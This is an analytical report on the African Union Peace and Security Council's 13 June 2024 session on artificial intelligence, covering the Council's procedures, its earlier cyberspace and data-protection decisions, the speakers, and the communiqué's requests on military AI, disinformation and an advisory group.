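# The African Union Peace and Security Council's first session on artificial intelligence, 13 June 2024

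## The Peace and Security Council and how AI came onto its agenda

The Peace and Security Council (PSC) is the African Union's standing body for preventing, managing and resolving conflicts. Fifteen of the Union's 55 member states sit on it at any time. On 13 June 2024, with Uganda in the chair, it held its 1214th meeting, the first it had devoted to artificial intelligence. The Council set out what it wanted from governments and from the AU Commission, the Union's secretariat, in the African Union's three-page *Communiqué* (2024), numbered PSC/PR/COMM.1214. Over about the previous two years, the Council had approached AI mostly through the topics of new media, cyberspace, data protection and digital development.

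### Powers and procedure

The African Union's *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council* (2002) is the Council's founding treaty. Heads of state and government adopted it in Durban on 9 July 2002, and it entered into force on 26 December 2003. Under Article 5, the Assembly, made up of these leaders, elects ten members for two years and five for three. The Assembly must respect regional balance and rotation, but a retiring member may seek re-election immediately. Ambassadors do most of the Council's work and must meet at least twice a month, while ministers and heads of state must each meet at least once a year.

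The chair passes to a new member every month, in alphabetical order. The chair draws up the provisional agenda from proposals by member states and the chairperson of the Commission, and no state may oppose the inclusion of an item. Members decide by consensus where they can. If they cannot, they decide procedural questions by a simple majority and all other questions by a two-thirds majority.

The Commission prepares the Council's business and has to carry out much of what the Council decides. Its chairperson alerts the Council to threats, supplies it with reports and must ensure the "implementation and follow-up" of its decisions, with help from the commissioner responsible for peace and security. The Council's secretariat is part of the Commission and relies on its staff and resources. So when the Council requests a study, Commission officials must find the time and money for it alongside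 their many other duties.

The Council's strongest powers under Article 7 are to authorise peace support missions, to recommend that the Assembly intervene in a state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, and to impose sanctions after an unconstitutional change of government. The article's list of powers does not mention technology, so a session on AI has to rest on broader provisions, such as those on anticipating conflicts, promoting arms control treaties, or monitoring whether states respect international humanitarian law (the law that limits how parties may fight an armed conflict). A catch-all provision also allows the Council to decide on "any other issue having implications" for peace, security and stability on the continent. In June 2024 the Council invoked Article 7 without citing a specific paragraph.

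Under the same article, all member states, including those outside the fifteen-member Council, agree that the Council acts on their behalf and that they will "accept and implement" its decisions in accordance with the Constitutive Act, the Union's basic treaty. In practice, much depends on the verb a decision uses. A government that the Council "encourages" to ratify a convention breaks no obligation if it doesn't ratify, and the only sanctions in Article 7 are for unconstitutional changes of government.

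The Council normally meets behind closed doors. It may instead hold an open session and invite non-member states, regional bodies, international organisations and civil society groups to join the discussion, though not to vote. The Council records its decisions in a formal text called a communiqué. This usually begins with recitals, which recall earlier decisions and name the speakers, followed by numbered paragraphs in which the Council commends, urges, requests or instructs. A communiqué records conclusions, so the debate cannot be reconstructed from it.

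### The decisions the session built on

The Council first considered a topic close to AI at its 1097th meeting, on 4 August 2022, titled "Emerging Technologies and New Media". The theme was still "relatively new" for the Council, according to *Emerging technologies and new media* (2022) by Amani Africa, an Addis Ababa research organisation that publishes previews and monthly digests of PSC meetings. Amani Africa's director of programmes gave one of the presentations that day, so the organisation was not purely an observer.

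The African Union's *Communiqué of the 1097th meeting of the PSC* (2022) uses the words "artificial intelligence" only once, in the job title of another speaker, the law professor Thompson Chengeta. Yet many of its concerns also apply to AI. The Council worried about fake news, hate speech, cyber-attacks and the growing influence of technology companies whose business depends on mass data collection. It asked the Commission to address the use of new technologies by terrorists and organised criminals, and their use for surveillance, repression and censorship. It also wanted the Commission to use the same technologies for mediation, peacemaking and peace support operations.

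In paragraph 8, the Council asked the Commission for a comprehensive study of how emerging technologies and new media affect democratic governance, peace and security, with policy options, and told it to report back. The Council set no deadline and added the words "based on available resources". Nearly two years later, Amani Africa noted that the request might come up in the AI session, but did not mention a finished study.

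Work on cyberspace moved faster. At its 1120th meeting, on 9 November 2022, the Council called for a Common African Position on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to an African Union progress report (2023). A Common African Position sets out the Union's agreed stance for use in international negotiations. Mohamed Helal, the Special Rapporteur who drafted this one for the AU Commission on International Law, later described the work in EJIL: Talk!'s *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*. It began with training, because few African governments had lawyers or technical experts to spare for the subject. More than 200 people took part in a three-part programme in 2023, which the Canadian foreign ministry funded and helped to organise.

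Helal submitted a first draft in May 2023 and consulted outside jurists and organisations, including the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In August the Council set up a working group open to every member state. The group met in Tunisia from 29 November to 1 December, with German and British funding, and settled the last paragraphs on 9 January 2024. Less than fifteen months passed between the Council's first call and adoption. Helal credits the collaborative process, but he also concedes that African governments' interests on cyberspace were broadly aligned from the start, and that these governments are neither the main targets nor the main perpetrators of hostile cyber operations. Both conditions helped, and they might not hold for a new subject.

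The Council adopted the position at its 1196th meeting. In the African Union's *Communiqué* (2024) of 29 January, numbered PSC/PR/COMM.1196, it affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace, including the rules on sovereignty, the use of force and the conduct of armed conflict. It sent the position to the Assembly for approval the following month. It also condemned a recent "massive" attack on the Commission's own computer systems. The communiqué does not mention AI. The June session inherited from it a method for turning a legal question into a continental position, and a Special Rapporteur who knew how to apply that method.

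At both meetings, the Council urged the remaining states to join the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cyber security and personal data protection. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 27 June 2014, but it needed fifteen ratifications to take effect. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth on 9 May 2023, and the treaty entered into force thirty days later, on 8 June, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force*.

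Only sixteen of the 55 member states had ratified the treaty, according to the list that the African Union (2024) issued on 8 July 2024, less than four weeks after the AI session. Just three of them had deposited their ratifications since the Council's appeal of August 2022. The Gambia, which chaired the August 2022 meeting, signed four months later but had not ratified. Uganda, which chaired the AI session, had neither signed nor ratified. The count was still sixteen in October 2025, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025). Chatham House attributes much of the low take-up to the treaty's design, which covers electronic transactions, personal data protection and cyber security in one instrument, whereas African governments have generally legislated on data protection and cyber security separately. This matters for AI because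 39 member states are not party to the Union's only treaty on data protection.

Elsewhere in the Union, communications ministers were developing AI policy in the narrower sense. Their committee met in November 2023 and produced a conceptual framework for a Continental AI Strategy, the Union's planned policy for developing and governing the technology. The Executive Council, made up of foreign ministers, endorsed the framework on 14–15 February 2024 and asked the Commission to speed up the strategy itself. The request takes up half a sentence in the African Union's seventeen-page *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees* (2024). In the same document, the foreign ministers stressed that none of its decisions should have financial, legal or structural implications for the Union, and left the funding to development banks, partners and the private sector.

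In its June communiqué, the PSC described this mandate more grandly, as a call for a strategy that would be "comprehensive, forward-looking, and action-oriented". That phrase is not in the Executive Council's decision, but it is in the Commission's notice for a round of public consultations, the African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024). The notice and the communiqué also share an accidental repetition of the word "potential", so whoever drafted the communiqué very likely worked from the Commission's wording.

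The consultations ran online from 19 to 24 April 2024 and covered four themes: opportunities, risks, capabilities and cooperation. Peace and security was not among them. The Commission framed the consultations around social and economic development, with legal safeguards for users and societies. The strategy was still unfinished when the PSC met in June. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) records that the Executive Council endorsed it in July.

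The United Nations had a similar gap. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The United States led the drafting. In June the PSC cited the resolution by its draft number, A/78/L.49; the adopted version is resolution 78/265.

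Much of the United Nations' *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) addresses African concerns. In it, states resolve to close digital divides between and within countries, and it calls for funding, technical assistance and technology transfer to developing countries on mutually agreed terms. But it covers only AI "in the non-military domain", which leaves out the hardest part for a council that deals with armed conflict. So in June 2024 the PSC had a legal position on cyberspace that did not mention AI, a continental strategy in preparation that was mainly about development, and a global resolution that excluded military uses.

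### How the session reached the calendar, and the problem before it

Uganda chaired the Council in June 2024. According to the summary in Amani Africa's *Provisional Program of Work for the Month of June 2024* (2024), the month's first session was to be on AI, on 11 June, as part of the commemoration of the Council's 20th anniversary. A revision on 3 June moved it to 13 June. The month's programme also included a summit on Sudan, a review of the Union's mission in Somalia and a field visit to South Sudan. Amani Africa called the topic timely, given the pace of AI development, but did not say who had proposed it or why it should mark the anniversary.

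The day before the meeting, Amani Africa published a fuller preview, *Looking into the future* (2024), which described the upcoming session as "virtual". The communiqué uses the phrase "open session" and has an Addis Ababa dateline, but neither shows whether participants met online.

The preview opens with the benefits. AI could improve conflict analysis and early warning, and could help mediators by reducing the gaps between what each side knows. It could supply real-time information on the movements of warring parties, which would make it easier to monitor ceasefires and compliance with the laws of war, find safe routes for fleeing civilians and deliver aid. Police and security services could use it to track criminal networks and armed groups. These are mostly statements of what the technology can do, and Amani Africa named no African ceasefire or mediation where anyone had tried it.

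Amani Africa gave slightly more evidence for the dangers. It referred to reports of deepfakes, meaning AI-made imitations of a person's voice or image, that impersonated political figures during elections in Nigeria and in Sudan's civil war, though it did not identify the reports. It also pointed to hate speech against women and minorities, cyber-attacks, and the possible use of AI in designing biological weapons. Surveillance tools that help police follow an insurgent group also help a government suppress dissent, and without transparent rules little separates the two uses. Control was another concern, since companies in the United States, Europe and China design most of these systems and African states have limited say over how they work.

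Amani Africa judged military use of AI "perhaps the most worrying" of all. It quoted the ICRC on the growing autonomy of weapons and on how machine learning could affect human decision-making in war. It knew of no data to suggest that military use of AI, particularly in autonomous weapons, was widespread, but it worried that the drones already spreading across African conflicts could evolve into systems that act on their own.

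A few of the preview's background facts need correcting. It said the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI was created in March 2024, but the Secretary-General announced it on 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), and the body had issued an interim report by that December. The Malabo Convention entered into force in June 2023, which the preview called its "ratification". The preview also counted six African co-sponsors of the General Assembly resolution, but the draft of 11 March already lists ten. These errors don't affect the main argument, though the one about Malabo makes the commitment sound broader than it was. Of the seven African countries that Amani Africa credited with national AI programmes, only Ghana, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal had ratified the treaty.

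Amani Africa mainly argued that there was no comprehensive data on how far anyone in Africa was using AI in peace, security and politics, and that the Council needed to establish the facts before making policy. It hoped the Council would ask the Commission for a team of African experts to collect them. The study that the Council had requested in August 2022 could have supplied at least some of this information.

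## Who spoke on 13 June 2024 and what is known of what they said

The Council names seven speakers in its communiqué. One press account reports what one of them, the Egyptian diplomat Ahmed Abdel Latif, told the meeting, and another reports a statement by Morocco, which the communiqué does not mention. No text or summary of the other six speeches appears to be public.

The seven names in the Council's communiqué match the list that Amani Africa published the day before, in the same order. The lists also share oddities, putting Abdel Latif's surname first and describing two other guests simply as "from" their organisations. Amani Africa and whoever drafted the communiqué probably copied the same programme, so the communiqué's list is weaker evidence of attendance than it seems. *AUPSC Communiqué*, a summary by the United Nations Office to the African Union (UNOAU), reports that all seven delivered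 remarks, but it follows the Council's communiqué closely and may have no other basis. The news site allAfrica separately confirms that Abdel Latif and the two AU commissioners took part. There is no particular reason to doubt that the others did too.

The meeting was probably online, at least in part. Amani Africa had announced a virtual session, and allAfrica reported that Abdel Latif joined virtually. The Council also met online for its summit on Sudan on 21 June and for an open session on 5 July, according to *Peace Dividends* (2024), the newsletter of the African Union Commission's Department of Political Affairs, Peace and Security (PAPS). The communiqué is headed Addis Ababa, but this is weak evidence of an in-person meeting because the Commission has its headquarters there. Some ambassadors may still have gathered in Addis Ababa while the guests joined by video.

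### The seven named speakers

The Council did not explain its choice of guests. Except in Abdel Latif's case, the best guide is the job each of them held.

Rebecca Amuge Otengo, Uganda's permanent representative to the African Union, gave the opening remarks because Uganda chaired the Council that month. This was a meeting of ambassadors. According to Amani Africa, the June programme had only one ministerial session, on refugees and displaced people, and one summit, on Sudan.

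Bankole Adeoye, the commissioner who heads PAPS, made an introductory statement. That department would handle most of what the Council might ask for on AI. Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, spoke next. Abou-Zeid's department was responsible for digital policy and was taking the Continental AI Strategy through a meeting of ministers that week.

Abdel Latif directed the Cairo International Center for Conflict Resolution, Peacekeeping and Peacebuilding. allAfrica linked the invitation to the centre's new role as co-chair of NeTT4Peace, the Network of Think Tanks for Peace, which brings African research institutes into the Union's work. In July 2024 the network helped run a policy session in Accra on how the Union and Africa's regional blocs could raise money together for peace and security.

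Bernardo Mariano Joaquim Junior was the United Nations' chief information and communications technology officer, with the rank of assistant secretary-general. The UN often briefs the Council, and the United Nations (2024) counted 30 such briefings in about a year in a report on its partnership with the African Union. The briefers usually work on conflicts or peacekeeping, whereas Mariano's office manages the UN's own technology. The Council evidently found his perspective useful, since the African Union Peace and Security Council (2026) listed him again among those who briefed its ministerial meeting on AI in April 2026.

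The last two guests came from outside government diplomacy. Samson Itodo was the executive director of Yiaga Africa, a Nigerian civil society organisation that works on elections and democracy, and later joined the AU's Advisory Group on AI, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*. The communiqué identifies Kennedy Javuru only by an affiliation with the Greater London Authority, the city government of London. Javuru is a Ugandan scholar of strategic communications, with a first degree from Makerere University and a doctorate from London Metropolitan University, according to Agaba's *Ugandan appointed to AU artificial intelligence advisory group*. Javuru advised the London authority on using new communication technologies in its decision-making, and also later joined the Advisory Group. It seems likely that the Ugandan chair suggested Javuru, though no published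 source confirms this.

The seven listed speakers worked mainly on information, elections and the running of institutions. None represented an army, an arms control body or a company that builds AI systems, although Amani Africa had called military use perhaps the most worrying aspect of the subject. Mohamed Helal, who had drafted the Union's legal position on cyberspace, is also not listed, yet in the same communiqué the Council asked the Special Rapporteur on cyberspace law to prepare a position on AI in armed conflict. Lawyers or humanitarian officials may have spoken for the "International Organizations" that the Council thanked without naming, but if not, the Council took up the law of war without hearing from a specialist in it.

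### What Abdel Latif and Morocco told the Council

According to allAfrica's account of 25 June, Abdel Latif said that AI could analyse data to predict conflicts early enough to prevent them, help monitor whether parties were carrying out a peace agreement, and help African countries deal with and adapt to the effects of climate change. Abdel Latif also warned that the technology could spread false information and hostile rhetoric, which might undermine the security of societies and feed conflicts.

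Most of this was already in Amani Africa's preview. Climate adaptation was new, but the Council did not include it in the communiqué. The allAfrica summary names no conflict that AI had helped to predict and no peace agreement that it had helped to monitor. Prediction is the most ambitious of the three uses, and it is useful only if governments act on the warnings, a difficulty the summary does not discuss.

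Abdel Latif also proposed that the think tanks in NeTT4Peace carry out in-depth studies of AI's effects on peace and security in Africa, to support the Council's work. The proposal addressed the lack of data that Amani Africa had pointed out the day before. The Council asked the Commission for a comprehensive study, but did not mention the network in that request. Think tanks appear in the communiqué only among the groups with which the Council wanted more dialogue.

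Morocco, a member of the Council, spent much of its statement on its own record. This account comes from MAP, the Moroccan state news agency, so it reflects what the government wanted known. The delegation stressed that Morocco and the United States were the initial co-sponsors of the General Assembly's AI resolution, and that 123 states had co-sponsored it by the day of adoption. It called the resolution the cornerstone of global AI governance and described Morocco's role in the negotiations as pivotal. Other African governments had also co-sponsored the resolution.

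The delegation traced Morocco's interest in new technology to a speech by King Mohammed VI in July 2008. It pointed to AI Movement, a research centre at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University that it described as the first of its kind in Africa, and said Morocco was willing to share its expertise with other African countries. It also cited a forum on AI as a lever for development, organised with UNESCO in Rabat from 3 to 5 June. More than 30 countries, about 15 of them African, were represented.

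The delegation linked AI to peace through an economic argument. It said that developing countries would save time, money, energy and staff if they made the best use of AI, and that these savings would "undoubtedly have a huge impact" on the conditions for peace and security. The argument has some merit, since a government that can run its services more cheaply has more to spend on the grievances behind many conflicts. But it also depends on two conditions that MAP's account does not address. The savings have to reach African governments or citizens rather than going mainly to the foreign companies that own the systems, and governments have to spend them on something that reduces conflict rather than on weapons or watching their opponents.

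The staff time that Morocco counted as a saving from automation could also mean lost jobs. *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026) urged the Council to examine how automation might affect jobs and social stability on a continent with a large young population and persistent unemployment. Neither Morocco nor the paper gave figures showing which effect is larger.

Assahifa's *AU* reports that Morocco made a separate statement that week to the African communications ministers about narrowing the digital divide and building an "inclusive, open and secure digital future". The two statements are easy to confuse because both meetings dealt with AI and took place under the African Union on overlapping dates.

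### How the Commission presented the subject

The Commission, which prepares the Council's meetings, had more influence over the session than any guest. The texts of Adeoye's and Abou-Zeid's statements do not appear to be public, and neither does a concept note for the session (the background paper that sets out a meeting's aims) or a Council annual report that describes the discussion. Most of what the Commission argued that day can therefore only be inferred.

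The best evidence of what the two commissioners said is the first numbered paragraph of the communiqué. In it, the Council commended the Commission for exploring how AI could promote peace, security and development together, and for carrying out the foreign ministers' request to speed up the Continental AI Strategy. So the Council treated the strategy as the Commission's main achievement on AI, and saw security as one part of a larger development project. The commissioners had presumably presented their work in much the same way, but the paragraph does not show how much time either of them gave to weapons, surveillance or elections.

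Abou-Zeid's remarks to the communications ministers give some idea of the approach. The African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024) reports that more than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June and unanimously endorsed the draft strategy and an African Digital Compact, a common position on digital development. Abou-Zeid told them that AI offered Africans "tremendous opportunities" for growth and social progress. The commissioner also wanted AI systems to reflect Africa's languages, cultures and history, hoped for a competitive African AI market, and mentioned risks as something to minimise. The press release mentions peace and security once, in a list of the strategy's aims that also includes education, health, agriculture, infrastructure and good governance.

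At the ministers' meeting, Nthati Moorosi, the Lesotho minister who chaired the committee's bureau, went beyond development and raised the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. Moorosi asked the countries working on the problem to take Africa's needs and circumstances into account. The published record does not show whether anyone raised it at the Council.

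The ministers finished on the day the Council met, giving the strategy, the Union's main AI policy, its first political endorsement. Abou-Zeid was on the programme of both meetings, but the Council's communiqué mentions only the foreign ministers' request of February, not the endorsement. The drafters may have completed that paragraph before the news reached them, or they may have considered the endorsement provisional because the strategy still had to go to the Executive Council. According to the African Union, the Executive Council approved it in Accra on 18–19 July.

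Adeoye's department gave its own account of the session in the October newsletter, of which Adeoye was editor-in-chief. The short item on the second page quotes nobody, and its headline began "Use AI to grow Africa's peace, security, stability". The department presented AI mostly as a tool for peace work, and the Council's requests as the Commission's own plans. It wrote that the Commission had "committed" to a study and planned to bring AI into peace processes, cyber security, early warning and the fight against disinformation. It repeated the Council's call for ethical use in line with international law, but left out the requests for rules on AI in military operations and for a legal position on AI in armed conflict, as well as the proposed Advisory Group.

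This fits Dersso and Habu's later description of the Council's approach in 2024 as "techno-optimism". Dersso, the founding director of Amani Africa, follows the Council closely, but the only evidence the two cited was one hopeful sentence in the communiqué's opening recitals about what AI could contribute to peace, democracy and development. Their description fits that sentence, the newsletter and Morocco's statement, but it fits Abdel Latif's speech less well and can't be checked for the remaining speakers.

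The Council's next AI session is better documented. In March 2025 the Commission published a speech in which its chairperson warned that unchecked AI would amplify existing threats through disinformation, cyber-attacks and even autonomous weapons, and called for a balance between benefits and risks (African Union, 2025). But the Commission had new leadership by then, so the speech is poor evidence of what Adeoye or Abou-Zeid had argued nine months earlier.

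### What the record leaves out

After the seven names, the Council took note of statements by "representatives of AU Member States and International Organizations", without naming them or saying how many there were. MAP's report shows that Morocco spoke. allAfrica's report puts Egypt at the meeting but leaves unclear whether its delegate spoke. Amani Africa had hoped to hear from four Council members that had co-sponsored the UN resolution (Djibouti, Equatorial Guinea, Morocco and Sierra Leone), but of these only Morocco is known to have spoken.

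The African Union Peace and Security Council (2024) called the meeting a "session publique" in the French version of the communiqué, and MAP also described it as a public session. However, no transcript appears to be available.

Readers also cannot infer what was said in the debate from the communiqué's decisions, because some of its wording predates the session. It shares phrases with the Commission's April notice, and its request for "relevant guidance on data protection and transparency" is almost word for word a suggestion in Amani Africa's preview. Either the drafters borrowed from the preview or Amani Africa had seen a draft. In both cases, the request does not prove that a member state asked for such guidance on 13 June.

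It is also unknown whether members disagreed. The communiqué mentions no vote or reservation, but it would look the same whether they had agreed at once or bargained over each line. They had reason to differ on surveillance, for example, because several governments would have had to accept limits on their own police and intelligence services. The Council had raised surveillance, repression and censorship in August 2022, but none of those words appears in the June 2024 communiqué. A member may have objected to the words, or the subject may not have come up.

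## What the communiqué decided and requested

The communiqué has eleven numbered paragraphs, none of which mentions money. The Council first commends the Commission's work so far. It then calls for more dialogue on AI and assigns tasks to governments, the Special Rapporteur on cyberspace law and, above all, the Commission. In the last paragraph, it "decides to remain actively seized of the matter", the usual phrase for keeping a subject on its agenda.

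### What the Council asked of governments

The Council used mild language in its requests to member states. In the African Union text, it "appeals" to those that have not joined the Malabo Convention to do so urgently and write it into national law, a request the Council had also made in 2022 and in January 2024. It "encourages" governments to work with private companies, develop AI strategies in line with the Union's guidelines, and set up rules and institutions for the responsible design, development and use of AI. It "urges" them to make sure that the technology complies with international law and human rights norms.

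The appeal to international law creates no new obligations, since governments already have to obey the treaties they have joined, but it weakens the argument that AI is too new for existing law to cover. The Council did not define "ethical" or "responsible" use, and it named no practice that governments should ban. A police chief deciding whether officers may use facial recognition on protesters would still have to consult human rights law.

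Governments also had few AU guidelines to follow, because the foreign ministers did not approve the Continental AI Strategy until the following month. The Council treated companies only as partners. It did not ask governments to place specific duties on the foreign firms that design most of the systems Africans use, although governments could do so through the national rules the Council encouraged.

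In paragraph 5, the Council asked governments and the Commission to argue for equal access to AI "products and services" for developing countries, to narrow the technological gap between North and South. This request concerned access for users, and the Council did not mention the computing power, data or training that Africans would need to build their own systems. Those needs became a major theme of its April 2026 session.

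Governments do not have to tell the Council what they have done about any of these points.

### Two Common African Positions

The Council asked for two separate Common African Positions on AI. They are easy to confuse, and later summaries sometimes leave one out. For example, Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025), a preview of the Council's next AI session, covers only the broader one.

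In paragraph 7, the Council "instructs" the Special Rapporteur on International Law and Cyber Space to prepare a position on the rules of international humanitarian law that govern AI in armed conflict. "Instructs" is the strongest verb in the communiqué, and the Council used it only once. The wording implies that this law already applies to AI, so the Special Rapporteur's job is to work out what it requires.

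The January 2024 position on cyberspace shows how that might look. Its drafter, Mohamed Helal, explained in EJIL: Talk! that nearly every section restates a legal rule and then applies it. The section on sovereignty, for example, begins with the duty to respect other states' territory and concludes that unauthorised access to computer systems in another state is unlawful. A position on AI could begin with the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters and then set out what a commander must check before relying on software that suggests targets.

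The new assignment is narrower than the cyberspace position, which also has sections on the use of force, human rights and attribution (establishing which state is responsible for an act). Paragraph 7 covers only humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. Dersso, the head of Amani Africa, was writing as a member of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the Union's main human rights treaty, when he pointed out in *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples’ Rights’ Focal Point* (2025) that human rights standards govern the use of AI in violence short of armed conflict. The position the Council ordered would usually not cover riots, police raids or the surveillance of opposition parties.

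The Council told the Special Rapporteur to consult departments of the AU Commission and other AU bodies. It did not provide for a working group of member states like the one that had settled the cyberspace text. But it had created that group only after seeing a draft, so it could do the same for artificial intelligence.

Under paragraph 10, the AU Commission is to prepare a position on how AI affects peace, security, democracy and development in Africa. This document is more political than legal, because the Commission can say what African governments want, including new law, while the Special Rapporteur has to say what the law already requires. If governments wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons, for instance, they could ask for it in this position.

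The Council linked the broader position to the United Nations' Summit of the Future, due in September 2024, and called for the "urgent development" of a Global Compact on AI. It did not say what the compact should contain or whether it should be binding. It also did not mention the Global Digital Compact, an agreement covering AI that governments were already negotiating for the same summit.

The timing was very ambitious, since the summit was about three months away and the cyberspace position had taken more than fourteen months. The Commission could have produced a short negotiating paper by September, but hardly a position that 55 governments had worked through as they had the one on cyberspace.

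### Nine requests to the Commission

Paragraph 8 contains nine requests to the Commission. They divide roughly into requests that promote the use of AI and requests for rules or guidance.

| Item | What the Commission should do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| i | Study the impact of AI on peace, security, stability, democracy and development | Research |
| ii | Bring AI into all peace processes, including mediation, reconciliation and reconstruction | Use |
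| iii | Develop frameworks to oversee AI in military operations | Rules |
| iv | Fight false information with AI tools, and address false information made with AI | Both |
| v | Strengthen cyber security with AI that detects and reduces digital threats | Use |
| vi | Promote AI-driven early warning of conflict | Use |
| vii | Encourage AI-driven education and business opportunities for young people and women | Use |
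| viii | Foster cross-border cooperation and harmonised regulation | Rules |
| ix | Provide guidance on data protection and transparency | Rules |

Four of the requests are to promote AI, three are for rules or guidance, one is for both, and one is for research. These counts are only a rough guide to the Council's priorities because the tasks differ so much in size. Promoting early warning software could mean a few workshops, while a serious framework for military AI would take years of negotiation.

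A bigger problem is that the Council asked for AI in "all peace processes" at the same time as it asked for a study of AI's effects. It attached no safeguard to the request for AI. Amani Africa had wanted the facts first. That might be wise in mediation, because mediators depend on confidential conversations, and a party to a conflict may speak less freely if a foreign company's software is transcribing or analysing what it says.

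The Council's approach has some merit, though. Its 2022 request for a study had apparently produced no report. If the Council had made every use of AI wait for a new study, mediators might have gone years without tools as simple as machine translation. As a compromise, the Council could have begun with low-risk uses, but it did not distinguish these from riskier ones.

The Council also did not specify whose operations its request on military AI covers. The Commission can write rules for the Union's own peace support missions, where it has a direct role. It cannot impose rules on national armies, which are the forces most likely to buy AI-enabled drones or targeting software. The Council asked for frameworks to oversee the "responsible integration" of AI, which assumes that armies will adopt it. It did not ask whether they should avoid some uses altogether, and it did not mention autonomous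 weapons or human control over the use of force.

The Council wanted AI tools to be used against misinformation and disinformation (false claims spread by mistake and on purpose, respectively), and it wanted the Commission to deal with the false material that AI generates. Software that finds false claims can also help censors find claims they want to suppress, but the Council included no protection for free expression in this request.

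The cyber security request is more one-sided, covering AI as a defence but not as a tool for attackers, a use Amani Africa had raised the day before the session. Before the next session, Amani Africa pointed out that new AI systems can also give attackers more targets. It had in mind past attacks on the Union's own computer systems.

The requests for harmonised regulation and for guidance on data protection depend heavily on governments. The Commission can draft model rules and explain good practice, but national parliaments and regulators have to adopt and enforce the rules.

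### The Advisory Group and the timetable

In paragraph 9, the Council asked the Commission to set up a "multidisciplinary" Advisory Group on AI, peace, security and good governance. PAPS was to lead, in coordination with the Department of Infrastructure and Energy. The Council did not specify the group's size, members or tasks. The Commission later filled in many of the details. Its description in the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* gives the group a renewable four-year term and a list of subjects that closely follows paragraph 8.

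In the same paragraph, the Council asks for options for governing AI across the continent, "including its military application", and for a report every six months. The English wording is ambiguous and could be read as making the Advisory Group responsible for reporting. The African Union's French version clearly requires the Commission to set up the group, propose the options and report. In its own description, however, the Commission linked the six-monthly reports to the group. The distinction matters because an advisory group can report on its own discussions but cannot account for the Commission's actions.

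Those reports are the only task with a measurable timetable. The Council did not specify a starting date, but counting from the session, the first would have been due in mid-December 2024. The Council wanted the study "as soon as possible" and the broader Common African Position "expeditiously". It gave no timing for the humanitarian law position or for the other eight requests in paragraph 8, including those on military frameworks and data protection.

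### How the text compares with Amani Africa's forecasts

Amani Africa's preview of 12 June ended with a list of things the Council might do. The list mixed predictions with recommendations, so a match with the communiqué does not show that Amani Africa influenced the text.

The Council did much of what Amani Africa had suggested. It appealed for ratification of the Malabo Convention and asked for a study, an expert body, and guidance on data protection and transparency. But Amani Africa wanted one team of African experts both to collect the missing data on the use of AI and to advise on the implications, whereas the Council gave the study to the Commission and did not connect the Advisory Group with it. The Council also asked about AI's "impact and implications", which researchers can discuss without collecting data on who uses which AI systems.

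The Council departed most clearly from Amani Africa's proposals on early warning. Amani Africa proposed that the Continental Early Warning System (CEWS), which collects and analyses signs of coming conflict, should track dangers from AI itself, whether used by states or armed groups. Analysts would warn the Council, for example, that a militia had acquired self-guiding drones, or that faked recordings of a candidate were spreading before an election. The Council instead asked for AI-driven systems that detect signs of conflict, such as software that might scan news reports for rising ethnic tension, and did not mention CEWS by name. The Commission could do both, but in June 2024 the Council asked only for AI to help detect conflict, so nobody had the job of watching continuously for harm from AI.

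In other respects the Council went further than the forecasts. Amani Africa was worried about military AI, but it did not predict a legal position on AI in armed conflict or a framework for military operations. It also did not predict the broader Common African Position or the call for a Global Compact.

Amani Africa's call for coherence had a mixed result. It hoped that the Council would urge the Union to bring its various efforts on AI together in one continental process. By June 2024 these included the communications ministers' strategy and a white paper on regulation, with a draft roadmap, from AUDA-NEPAD, the Union's development agency. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had also decided in 2021 to study AI and human rights.

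The Council called for a "harmonized approach", asked governments to align national strategies with AU guidelines, and told two Commission departments to coordinate on the Advisory Group. It also commended the Commission's work on the Continental AI Strategy. But it did not mention the white paper or the human rights study, and it did not explain how the new documents it wanted should fit with the strategy. Military AI, for example, comes up in the humanitarian law position, the frameworks for military operations and the governance options, but no one is in overall charge of it.

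The Advisory Group's work could easily overlap with work under the continental strategy. According to Amani Africa, the strategy's framework also called for an expert group on AI's impact on peace and security. It insisted that the two be understood as the same group, which the Council could have made clear by adding a clause. In June 2026, Dersso and Habu were still warning about fragmented AI policy in the Union.

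### Was the Council too optimistic?

Dersso and Habu wrote that in June 2024 the Council "came across as an AI optimist". Amani Africa's *April Monthly Digest 2026* (2026) described the Council's session that April as a shift from its "techno-optimism streak".

The opening recitals support this view, since they praise AI's potential and name no danger. The word "risks" appears only twice in the communiqué, in the paragraph commending the Commission and in the request on false information. By contrast, the African Union's communiqué of April 2026 lists disinformation, cyber threats, data exploitation and misuse in conflict before its first numbered paragraph. Other readers also took the 2024 text as mainly hopeful. UNOAU's summary highlighted AI's "positive potential" and left out the requests on military use and the law of war.

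The numbered paragraphs suggest that the Council saw risks in AI as well as benefits. The Council referred to international humanitarian law three times, ordered a legal position on AI in armed conflict, and asked for oversight of AI in military operations. It also wanted national regulation, data protection guidance and a response to AI-generated falsehoods.

Dersso and Habu are right about the tone of the recitals, but their label fits the decisions poorly. The Council asked for safeguards without explaining what they should guard against, so Commission officials drafting a military framework could not tell whether it was most worried about mistaken targets, machines that act without human approval, or armed groups getting hold of the technology.

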